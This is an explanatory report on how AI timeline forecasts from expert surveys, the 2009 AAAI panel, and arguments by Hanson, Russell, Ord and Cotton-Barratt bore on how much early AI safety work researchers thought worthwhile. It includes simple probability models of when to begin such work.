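# How researchers' beliefs about AI timelines shaped early safety research priorities

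## The question and the period it covers

An AI timeline is a person's belief about when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability, usually the ability to do whatever people can do. AI safety research aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than to make them more capable. From about 2000 to the early 2020s, very few people did safety research with such advanced AI in mind. Most researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, did not work on the subject, and many of them said such AI was too far off to worry about. Long timelines may have caused this neglect, but that explanation needs testing because many of the same researchers granted that the problem was real.

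*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from May and June 2016 of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 replied. Some respondents read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly advanced AI might do exactly what people asked for rather than what they wanted. Seventy percent of them said the problem he described was at least moderately important, but 63% said working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and about 8% said it was more valuable. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level machines would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction.

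Few people were acting on such odds. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates worldwide spending on the problem in 2014 at $1.75 million, almost all of it at two institutes. By the end of 2016, the AI company DeepMind probably had three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them new. These industry figures are based on conversations and hearsay, but even if they are far off, the field was tiny.

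The surveys suggest that this pattern was not due only to how far off researchers expected advanced AI to be. The pooled forecast in the 2016 survey gave even odds of machines outdoing people at every task within 45 years, but it also gave a 10% chance within nine years, which is well inside a working career. When Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put similar questions to 2,778 researchers in late 2023, the even-odds date had moved much closer, to 2047. Some 54% now called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, but they still did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems. This does not rule out distance as an explanation, since 2047 was still 24 years away.

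### Terms

A timeline has to specify a level of AI. Both surveys asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Other people use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which refers more loosely to AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Small differences in wording can change the forecast a good deal. In 2016, Grace and colleagues' main question, which concerned all tasks, put the 50% point 45 years away, but when they asked a subset of respondents about the automation of all occupations, it was 122 years away.

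It also needs probabilities. Respondents in these surveys gave three pairs of a year and a probability. A person might say 10% by 2030, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2150. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve F(t) through the three points, showing that person's probability of arrival by each year t, and averaged the curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The median timeline is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and averaging both require judgment calls. The choice of question does too. In 2023, the forecasts of respondents who named a year for each probability reached 50% in 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who named a probability for each year.

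The average also doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. A pooled 10% chance within nine years could mean that everyone gave 10%, or that one respondent in ten was certain and the rest gave no chance. In the second case, a tenth of the respondents would have a reason to start safety work immediately.

A single person's timeline usually spans a wide range of dates too. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI very soon. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. People who look for a single date in a forecast like this misread it. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January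 2026 by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, lists newspapers that compared the most likely year from an old forecast with the median from a new one and treated the whole gap as a change of mind.

The early part of a researcher's probability distribution over arrival dates matters most for research priorities. A researcher with a median of 2060 for advanced AI and a 10% chance of its arrival within a decade has a long timeline, but also a fair reason to want some safety work done now. Describing this view as "decades away" conveys the median but omits the 10% chance of early arrival.

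Here a short timeline means expecting such AI within about two decades, and a long one means expecting it only after many decades. The terms had roughly these meanings before 2022. Helen Toner, a former board member of the AI company OpenAI, recalls a 2016 post that used 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, define it more broadly, calling a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person or institution, or of humanity as a whole. Definitions of safety research vary even more. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, included work on making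 systems robust and trustworthy. It found that 68% favoured giving safety more priority, up from 47% in 2016, but notes that the difference in definitions may explain the rise. AI Impacts used a much narrower definition, counting only organisations that explicitly set out to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines and leaving out mainstream computer science on verifying and controlling software.

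A problem is neglected if it attracts little money, few people and few papers relative to how important researchers themselves rated it. A small field is not neglected if everyone thinks its problem is trivial. The test is whether stated priority (what people say deserves work) differs from revealed priority (what they fund or do). The two can legitimately differ when an important problem has low tractability, meaning that a given amount of work is unlikely to bring much progress on it now. A third of the 2016 respondents thought Russell's problem was harder than others in the field, and some of them may have meant that it was less tractable when they called work on it less valuable.

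### Whether and when

People who said that advanced AI was not worth worrying about could sound alike in conversation, whether they meant that it would come late or that it would never come. Toner's *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* describes some people dismissing the problems of AGI as "science fiction" and others putting them off until later.

The probability that such AI arrives by year t is p × G(t), where p is the probability that it ever arrives and G(t) is the probability that it arrives by year t if it arrives at all. Two researchers could both give a 20% chance by 2040 for different reasons. One is sure that the technology will come but expects it to take a long time, so p is 1 and G(2040) is 0.2. The other gives a 25% chance that it is possible, but thinks that if it is, it will probably come soon, so p is 0.25 and G(2040) is 0.8. The second researcher has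 no median timeline, because their total probability of arrival never reaches 50%.

The first person can sensibly propose waiting to act on safety, since most of the probability lies later and more evidence will be available by then. The second has little to gain by waiting because, in this person's view, the danger is probably close if it exists at all.

The main surveys cannot distinguish long timelines from disbelief that HLMI will ever come. The curves that Grace and colleagues fitted in 2016 and 2023 always eventually reach 100%, so a respondent who doubts that HLMI will ever come appears in the results as one who expects it very late. Respondents were also told to assume that HLMI will exist at some point when they answered the question about good and bad outcomes. Some of the apparent long timelines in these data may therefore be disbelief.

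### Four readings

There are four ways to read the link between long timelines and little safety work.

The simplest explanation, the distance reading, is that researchers worked on other things because they thought the danger was far off. Toner calls the old dispute between "prepare now" and "that would be a waste of time" perfectly sensible, and on this reading both sides also meant what they said. If this reading is correct, we should find that among people who rate the danger equally, those who expect AI sooner do more safety work, and that individuals take up the work after their timelines shorten.

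On the pretext reading, people said advanced AI was too distant to justify safety work, but their actual reasons were different, such as a lack of problems to get started on, fear for their reputations, or the rewards of an ordinary research career. They need not have been lying, since it is easy to believe a respectable reason for doing what one was going to do anyway. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public arguments about AI risk into their steps, records six speakers who go further and blame delays in safety work on complacency and denial. They say researchers censor themselves or reason their way to comforting conclusions because the risks are unsettling. This shows that some people make the charge, but not that it is correct. If the pretext reading is true, we would expect people whose timelines shorten to go on as before and offer a new reason, and we would expect money, status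 or workable problems to draw people into safety work even when their timelines have not changed.

On the common-cause reading, a third belief produced both the long timelines and the neglect. The most likely candidate is doubt about AGI itself, which is the "whether" question again. Someone who finds the whole idea confused will give a distant date if a survey requires one and will also see no point in safety work, but neither opinion causes the other. If this reading is right, timelines should predict very little about safety work among people who take AGI seriously.

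Last, the reverse reading is that people's work and loyalties shape their timelines. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that in an earlier expert survey, respondents from AGI groups gave the earliest dates. This could be selection, since people who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it, and selection would fit the distance reading equally well. But there is also at least one report of influence. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague at the AI Futures Project, moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, in part, as he remembers it, "due to spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Three years earlier, he had been discounting short timelines because people in AI safety were selected for them. If the reverse reading is true, people's dates should move after they change jobs or social circles, not before.

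The four readings can all be partly true, of different people or of the same person. They are also hard to tell apart using a single survey. For example, the distance, common-cause and reverse readings all predict that researchers with short timelines will value safety work more. It is more informative to know whether researchers changed their timelines or their work first, and what else changed in between.

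### The period

Predictions of long AI timelines predate organised concern about AI. In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie polled the audience of a lecture series in London, and most expected human-level machines to take 50 years or more. This report covers the period from 2000, when an organisation devoted to AI safety first appears in the table below, to the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Most of the dates come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

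| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others found the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| 2008–09 | The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, holds a panel on AI's long-term future |
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a many-layered neural network, wins an image-recognition contest by a wide margin |
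| 2014 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on the risks of machines far cleverer than people |
| 2015 | AI researchers and safety advocates meet in Puerto Rico (January); OpenAI's founders announce the company (December) |
| 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol (March); six researchers publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (June) |
| 2020 | OpenAI unveils GPT-3, a large language model |
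| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

Safety work grew unevenly over these years. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) counts events in the field by year and finds almost nothing until 2012 or 2013, then a surge from 2015 to 2017, though its author warns that the counts partly reflect how densely the events were collected. Headcounts are also rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 50 full-time technical researchers in 2015, but a reader who was around at the time guessed at most 30, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. The same author estimates about 300 for 2022.

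That growth does not fit easily with the simplest form of the distance reading. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the safety field grew several times over, while the pooled even-odds date for HLMI barely moved, from 2061 to 2060. The newcomers may have been people whose own estimates had moved earlier, which a pooled figure would hide. After ChatGPT, the even-odds date moved 13 years earlier in a single year, but public attention and government interest rose at the same time, so the causes are harder to separate from then on.

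The forecasts can now be checked against some of the facts. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that the leading AI systems already count as AGI. Ord, writing for Forethought, would use a slightly higher standard but agrees that the matter is debatable. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

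## Arguments over whether distant AI calls for safety work now

A danger can be decades away and still need work today, as climate change does. The "too early" argument therefore cannot rest on a long timeline alone. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. AI capable of serious harm is far off.
2. Safety work from today will not fit the systems that eventually arrive, since nobody knows what form they will take.
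3. Later researchers will know more and have more resources.
4. People have better uses for their effort now.

Only the first is about timelines. Someone who says "it's too early" may be relying on the second, and could still say it if their timeline halved.

### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson, who once worked in AI research, defended all four premises in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several. He expected AI to be a large part of the world when it came and to deserve a fair amount of effort at some point, but he objected to starting so early.

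Hanson said that with most problems, people do better to wait until the problem appears in a substantial form, because they will know more by then and will still have the resources they saved. He asked his interviewers to imagine telling people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. It would have been absurd, he said, for them to build research fields on these subjects. In his view, a field is worth building only shortly before people need it, when the time left roughly matches the time it takes to build.

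Hanson separated solving actual problems from thinking in general terms about what might go wrong. Most of the eventual effort goes into solving problems, which is hard to do without real systems. Engineers designing a nuclear plant do study failures that have never happened, but they have a particular plan to check pipe by pipe. General thinking can start earlier, but Hanson thought a hundred people were probably enough for it, and perhaps even ten. He wanted at least a few people doing it, because somebody has to know the subject well enough to notice when it's time for more work.

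This position is less hostile than it sounds, since Hanson's hundred was of the same order as the number of full-time technical safety researchers at the time. He said he worried more about how much attention AI risk took from people who think seriously about the future than about how many academics worked on it. He also feared a "crying wolf" effect. Enthusiasts have said for 50 years that the time for space colonisation is now, and the public has learned to ignore them. If people keep hearing that dangerous AI is close, they may not listen when it is.

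Hanson accepted that one scenario would justify early work. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that an AI might improve so quickly, and in one place, that nobody could influence it once the process began. If AI will arrive that way and nobody can predict when, people can only act beforehand. Hanson accepted this reasoning but considered the scenario unlikely because progress is rarely "lumpy", meaning it seldom comes in a few big jumps. He pointed out that the most-cited papers in any academic field receive only a small share of all its citations, and that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800.

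Citations are rather indirect evidence, because they measure how much other academics use an idea rather than what a machine can do. Small steps can also have sudden results, as they do in Hanson's own account of human evolution. He thinks modest improvements on the chimpanzee brain took our ancestors past a threshold at which they could accumulate culture, and that this allowed humans to advance rapidly.

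Hanson named several findings that would change his mind, the most obvious being single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. Researchers could test for this by building systems with different overall designs and putting different amounts of work into each. His view would stand if a better design gave a 10% advantage, but if the advantage were tenfold or a hundredfold, one team could suddenly get far ahead of the rest. Evidence of a major structural difference between human and other primate brains would also sway him.

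He would also start earlier if experienced researchers went through the unsolved problems one by one and judged that they were close to being solved. He suggested that it might be time to set up a tracking system that people could use to decide when to begin building the field. The interviewers described researchers who were preparing for AI that resembled current systems. He had no objection to their plans if one assumed that such methods would produce human-level AI within 20 years, but he doubted that they would.

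Hanson restated the argument in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), adding that money invested now will buy much more analysis later. He was puzzled that many people had given up Yudkowsky's scenario of a sudden jump but still thought safety work was urgent. The replies below all try to explain the urgency without assuming such a jump.

### How long preparation takes

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that the right time to worry about a problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. In his example, if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, the world would start work at once rather than wait until 2068, because no one could say in advance how long the work would take. Russell was answering the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, who had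 compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

If the danger is T years away and preparation takes L years, work has to begin within T − L years. Judging whether there is time to spare therefore requires knowing something about L, even when T is large.

Russell has also compared the arrival of advanced AI to that of aliens. In a 2014 article in The Independent, he and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek imagined a superior civilisation telling humanity "We'll arrive in a few decades" and humanity replying that the aliens should call when they get here. In the version in Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells, the aliens give 30 to 50 years' notice and receive an out-of-office reply.

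The asteroid analogy is a good answer to someone who thinks distance alone is a reason to wait. It is a weaker answer to someone who thinks early work won't fit the AI that is eventually built, because astronomers would know the asteroid's path and engineers could start designing something to deflect it. The alien analogy is closer to AI because nobody would know much about the aliens, but that also makes it less clear what people should do for 30 years, apart from keeping watch and thinking about the possibilities, which Hanson was willing to support.

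The comparisons also assume different timelines, about 50 years for the asteroid and about a thousand for Hanson's medieval researchers. Hanson and Russell in effect apply the same test, that the time needed to build a field should match the time left, but they disagree about the numbers. There is little evidence on the time needed, but the safety field took seven years to grow from 50 or fewer technical researchers to about 300, and having researchers is only a start. If building the field and finding a solution take 30 years in total, Hanson can wait for most of a century, but someone with a 40-year timeline has to start within a decade.

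Some people who called for early safety work did not have short timelines. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni surveyed his colleagues in 2016 and treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) replied that by this logic people should ignore climate change as well. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. Dafoe and Russell also quote Nick Bostrom, who thought that the experts he had surveyed put too little probability on late dates. If disagreement over early safety work came simply from disagreement over how distant AI is, we would not expect these views from Russell and Bostrom, two of the best-known advocates of such work.

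Dafoe and Russell also warn against confident forecasts that AI is far off. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called extracting energy from atoms "moonshine", and within 24 hours Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is one famous case, and Hanson could reply with several past booms in which people wrongly thought AI was near. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) recommends distrusting confident claims in both directions, because advanced AI depends on breakthroughs in algorithms, which are much harder to predict than computing hardware. Someone who takes that advice should assign a real probability to early arrival, even if their median estimate is far away.

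The first premise is much harder to defend now than when Hanson gave his interview. Schubert (2026) argues in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that a cautious attitude to evidence might have favoured long timelines ten or even five years ago but may no longer do so. Still, we can't use today's evidence to judge whether waiting was reasonable given what people knew in 2010 or 2019.

### Which work benefits from an early start

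Ord gives a more mixed answer in his 2014 essay on the timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk. He agrees with Hanson that people are "nearsighted" about the future, and find it harder to tell what form a threat will take the further away it is. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk mattered more or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

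But Ord says other kinds of work are more valuable early on. It is best to find out early that a movement is going in the wrong direction. Training is useful for longer if it comes at the start of a career. Recruitment can compound, and Ord thinks an extra hour of it early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He guesses that work on growth or direction could be ten times as valuable now. Some research also has to go through a long series of stages, each depending on the last, so adding people at the end can't fully make up for a late start. Ord is least sure of this point, because the business examples he knows of lasted a couple of years at most.

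Expert surveys at the time suggested that most of the risk from AI was about 25 to 35 years away. Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade concentrating on growing the effort and setting its direction, and leave most specialist research until later. He made exceptions for research that would show whether the risk was credible, earn the subject academic respect or keep a movement going.

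These multiples are rough guesses, but the reasoning matters for the question of neglect. A person who accepts the second and third premises has a reason to put off technical research, but not yet a reason to do nothing, since they could recruit, train or raise money. Hanson rejected field-building too, but that required the further claim that AI would take much longer to arrive than a field takes to build.

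The third premise, about resources, depends on somebody actually saving them for later. A researcher who turns down safety work to improve speech recognition may be making a good choice, but has put nothing aside for safety research in 2050. Savings can also disappear. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) roughly estimates that funding in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, to about $46 billion. One of the funders it names, the FTX Foundation, collapsed in late 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it.

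If the world will later be rich and worried enough to spend heavily on safety, that can even be a reason to spend now, because extra money does less good when added to a large budget than to a tiny one.

### Planning for more than one date

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked with Ord at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned this point into a model. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) compares a case where roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years with one where it arrives in 20 to 70 years. He says almost everyone agreed that the later case was much more likely. But future researchers can help prepare for that case. If AI comes soon, only people working today can help, and few will have had time to work on its safety, so each extra person makes more difference.

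When nobody knows how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt suggests, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra unit of work is then worth 1/r, where r is all the work the problem will ever receive before people need the solution. The value of extra work on the soon case, compared with the later case, is:

v(S) / v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

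Here p is the probability of the case and n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at the institute. Their median estimates made the soon case 0.22 times as likely as the later case and work on it 1.5 times as relevant, with the later case receiving 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the soon case was about three times as valuable, even though that case was less likely.

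His second model assumes that work on a problem attracts more work, so an early boost to a field keeps growing with the field. The calculation then uses the work done so far instead of the total future work. Given a median estimate that the later case had received three times as much work, the ratio is 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which now favors the later case.

Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The inputs were so uncertain that the ratio in the first model ranges from about 0.12, using the lowest estimate for each term, to about 150, using the highest. The models also compare safety work only with other safety work, so a machine learning researcher can't use them to decide whether to leave their current project. But they do show that believing AI will probably come late is not enough to justify ignoring the chance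 that it comes early. The short overview *Timing of existential risk mitigation* draws the same lesson and recommends dividing resources among several possible dates.

Cotton-Barratt also saw a reason why people might avoid work on early arrival even if it was worth doing. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI comes soon. If it doesn't, the chance will usually look in hindsight as if it had been close to zero, and anyone who spent 20 years preparing will seem to have wasted them. In this case a long timeline does lead people to neglect the work, but because they fear looking silly, not because they think the work has little value.

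### Safety work that short timelines discourage

If AI is coming soon, some safety projects won't be finished in time. Cotton-Barratt thought early arrival favoured working directly on the problem over encouraging more people to enter the field, which could take decades to produce results. It might also favour assuming what kind of AI will arrive and solving the problem for that kind, although a more comprehensive approach would be better if there were more time.

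Shorter timelines weaken the case for slow foundational theory. A mathematician trying to work out what it means for any reasoning machine to have a goal might need 25 years, and then others would need more time to apply the results. That project makes good sense if the median estimate for advanced AI is 2100, and much less if it is 2035. So if a researcher's timeline shortens and they give up theory or stop recruiting students, their timeline may still be influencing their choices, even though a count of how much safety work people do wouldn't show it.

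### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much a timeline can matter compared with tractability. Suppose that AI has the same chance of arriving every year, if it has not arrived already. With a median of M years, the probability that it arrives within t years is:

P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/M)

Let P(20) be the chance that AI arrives within 20 years, and c the chance that safety work done now is useful for the systems that arrive. The case for working now depends on the chance that both happen, P(20) × c.

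| Median timeline | Arrival within 20 years | Case for work if c is 1% | Case for work if c is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 13% | 0.13% | 3.9% |
| 44 years | 27% | 0.27% | 8.1% |
| 15 years | 60% | 0.60% | 18% |

Shortening a median timeline from 100 years to 15 is a huge change of opinion, but it strengthens the case for early work by a factor of only about five. Raising c, the chance that early work carries over, from 1% to 30% strengthens it thirtyfold. Someone who expects AI in a century and puts c at 30% therefore has a case over six times as strong as someone who expects AI in 15 years and puts c at 1%.

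This is partly arithmetic, because raising a 13% chance of arrival within 20 years to certainty multiplies it by less than eight, whereas the chance that work carries over can be arbitrarily small. The 1% and 30% are also illustrations, and nobody measured how much researchers actually differed on this.

The most important assumption is that the chance of AI arriving is the same each year. This fits the pooled forecasts reasonably well. With a median of 44 years, it gives a 13% chance of arrival within nine years, compared with the 10% given by researchers surveyed in 2016. But Hanson told AI Impacts that it makes the chance of early arrival too high. If progress comes in many small steps and we are far from the end, arrival in the next few years is much less likely than arrival in any given year near the median.

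If the date instead follows a bell curve around the median, with a standard deviation of 30% of the median, the chance of arrival within 20 years is about 0.4% for someone with a median of 100 years and 87% for someone with a median of 15. The timeline then changes the case for work more than two hundredfold, far more than tractability does. So the result in the table holds for people whose forecasts are spread over many years, but not for someone like Hanson, who is confident that AI will be late.

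The calculation also treats timeline and tractability as independent, but they probably aren't. People who expect AI in 15 years will often expect it to resemble today's systems, so they will think today's work is more likely to carry over. If a change of timeline moves someone from the top left of the table to the bottom right, their case for safety work becomes about 140 times stronger.

Finally, the example counts only arrivals within 20 years and assumes the work is ready whenever AI comes. A theory that takes 25 years to finish is useful only if AI has not arrived by then. With a constant yearly chance of arrival, the probability of that is 84% for a median of 100 years and 31% for a median of 15, so the longer timeline gives a stronger case for working on such a theory.

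For anyone with a widely spread forecast, then, the "too early" argument depends mostly on premises other than the timeline. One is that today's work, including recruitment and training as well as technical research, has very little chance of carrying over. Another is that there is a better use for the effort. The argument also requires something the four premises leave out, that waiting is safe because clear warning signs will appear early enough to build a field and solve the problem. Hanson believed this and explained why, but the claim that AI is decades away is not by itself a reason to believe it.

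## Expert panels and surveys before 2015

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and the president of AAAI, commissioned a panel of 25 AI researchers to consider the long-term future of their field. Until then, AAAI had paid almost no attention to the social effects of AI, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Horvitz told the magazine that even people who found the worst scenarios crazy or improbable should want to know whether they could do something about them in advance.

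### The AAAI panel

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. The members were well-known researchers, including Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz, Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng. Russell would later answer arguments made by Etzioni and Ng. AAAI asked the panel to consider the "nature and timing" of possible successes in AI, including human-level machines, and to respond to fears that people might lose control of them. The panel split into three groups. One, on "Pace, Concerns, Control", took up those fears, while the other two dealt with shorter-term problems and with ethics and law.

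*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report by Horvitz and Selman (2009), described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about any large-scale loss of control. The group on pace and control suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". But the panellists also agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could work out how likely one was.

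Being "actionable" and being "shorter-term" are different reasons for preferring a problem, and Horvitz and Selman did not indicate which mattered more. They also gave no date for human-level AI and no probability for the outcomes they called unlikely, so it is hard to tell whether the panellists thought dangerous AI was far off or would never come.

The panellists had no general objection to preparing early. They imagined malware that could learn about its victims and reason about how to harm them. As far as they knew, nobody had made any, but they still recommended research on defences before evidence of such crimes appeared. Hanson, by contrast, advised waiting until a problem took substantial form. Unlike runaway AI, this threat was easy for the panellists to imagine, and they could name fields where people could start work, such as cryptography and intrusion detection.

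The report does address the pace of progress when it compares AI with biology. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of altering DNA. The biologists had only recently learned to modify genetic material, and some of their experiments were under a moratorium. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and that its researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts.

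This comparison is the best support in the report for the distance reading because it ties the lack of urgency to slow progress. It explains why AI researchers saw no need for emergency measures like those of 1975. It explains less well why so few of them did any safety research, since that research can go on for years without an emergency.

### McAllester's dissent

David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the group on pace and control but did not share its confidence. He told The New Yorker that he was uneasy about claiming to be 99% certain that people were safe for fifty years, and said that such a claim "feels like hubris to me."

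McAllester had said similar things at the time. In *The Singularity*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009) reported a conversation in which McAllester would not commit to a date but thought that computers could outthink people within a couple of decades, and definitely would eventually. McAllester expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and would notice this when automated help systems became useful. Later would come an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer repeatedly improves itself. Fortnow believed that people think in ways computers never can, so neither man thought that computers outthinking people was certain but distant.

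McAllester objected to the panel's confidence. To be 99% sure of fifty safe years, a person has to believe that the chance of such AI arriving in that time, multiplied by the chance that it then causes disaster, is below 1%. Someone who gives arrival a 20% chance would have to put the chance of disaster, if such AI arrives, below 5%. Many people might accept those numbers, but the interim report contains no such calculation.

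### What changed after 2009

About five years after the panel, its co-chair, Selman, looked back on it in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He recalled a general sentiment that AI needed careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action". Warnings had come from outside the field and seemed alarmist. Since then, he wrote, the sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, and progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically.

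Selman's main explanation was that machine perception had begun to work after more than 50 years. Researchers had developed methods for planning, reasoning and search that assumed something else would supply a description of the world, but robots could not really see or hear. He described even Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, as driving around "blind". Once neural networks could recognise images and speech, engineers could feed the results into these older methods, which made them more useful.

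He added that the core ideas behind the networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed far more computing power and data. Researchers had not predicted the advance, and many had given up on neural networks.

These slides are the most direct testimony that AI researchers became more concerned because they thought progress was getting faster. Tom Mitchell, another panellist, gave The New Yorker a compatible account. He said that human-level AI would be very far away if intelligence consisted of a million separate tricks, but that computer vision had turned out not to need a million tricks. He no longer felt, as he had 25 years earlier, that there were "gaping holes".

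But Selman was one person recalling the mood of a group, and he did not count how many people had changed their minds. He also described the earlier mood in two ways. In the slides, he said the panel saw no urgency. To The New Yorker, he described the mood as "This is interesting, but it's all academic—it's not going to happen." The first description fits the reading that the panel thought human-level AI was far off, but the second sounds like disbelief. If it was disbelief, seeing machine perception work may have persuaded people that human-level AI was possible as well as closer.

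Other events happened in the same years, including the publication of Bostrom's book. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes Stuart Russell, who found that senior researchers who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". Some of the change Selman noticed may therefore have come from researchers becoming more willing to talk about their concerns.

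Surprising progress did not always change researchers' minds. In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that machines would need at least another twenty years of basic research before they could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio kept his view of how far away intelligence was, telling The New Yorker that the system was only associating objects with words and did not understand what it saw.

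Selman wrote that although more researchers now saw human-level AI as approaching, they had no consensus on what to do about it. He thought the most promising direction was to build in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a second AI that monitored the first. The sceptical panel of 2009 had already supported research on verifying behaviour. So in Selman's account, faster progress made the subject seem more urgent, but one of his main research priorities had changed little.

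### The early surveys

Published forecasts might show whether researchers' timelines changed as Selman described. Several groups polled experts between 2005 and 2013, but they asked different people about different things.

In 2006, fifty years after the field's founding meeting at Dartmouth College, organisers of the AI@50 conference there put multiple-choice questions to participants. The audience included many prominent researchers, some graduate students and a few theoreticians. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) later published some of the results. The organisers had asked for the earliest date when machines could "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 votes, 23 were for some time in the next 50 years, 50 for later, and 50 for never.

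This poll separates "late" from "never" better than the larger surveys that followed, and the two answers were equally common. But the answers depended a good deal on the wording. When organisers asked the same day how soon people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine, only 14% chose "never". Some who ruled out "every other aspect" of intelligence may have been thinking of feelings or consciousness, which a machine might not need to be dangerous.

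In March 2009, a few weeks after the Asilomar meeting, people trying to build general AI met in Washington for the AGI-09 conference. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 of them for *How long until human-level AI?* (2011). According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), the median respondent gave even odds that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires conversing well enough to be taken for a person. When asked to imagine $100 billion in funding, respondents moved their dates by only a few years.

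Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, reported that four of the 21 respondents gave more than a 60% chance of a negative outcome for humanity, whether an open-source project, the US military or a private company built AGI first. Seventeen respondents said they were actively doing AI research. The four pessimists may not have been among them, but the survey still suggests that people who expect AGI soon often respond by trying to build it.

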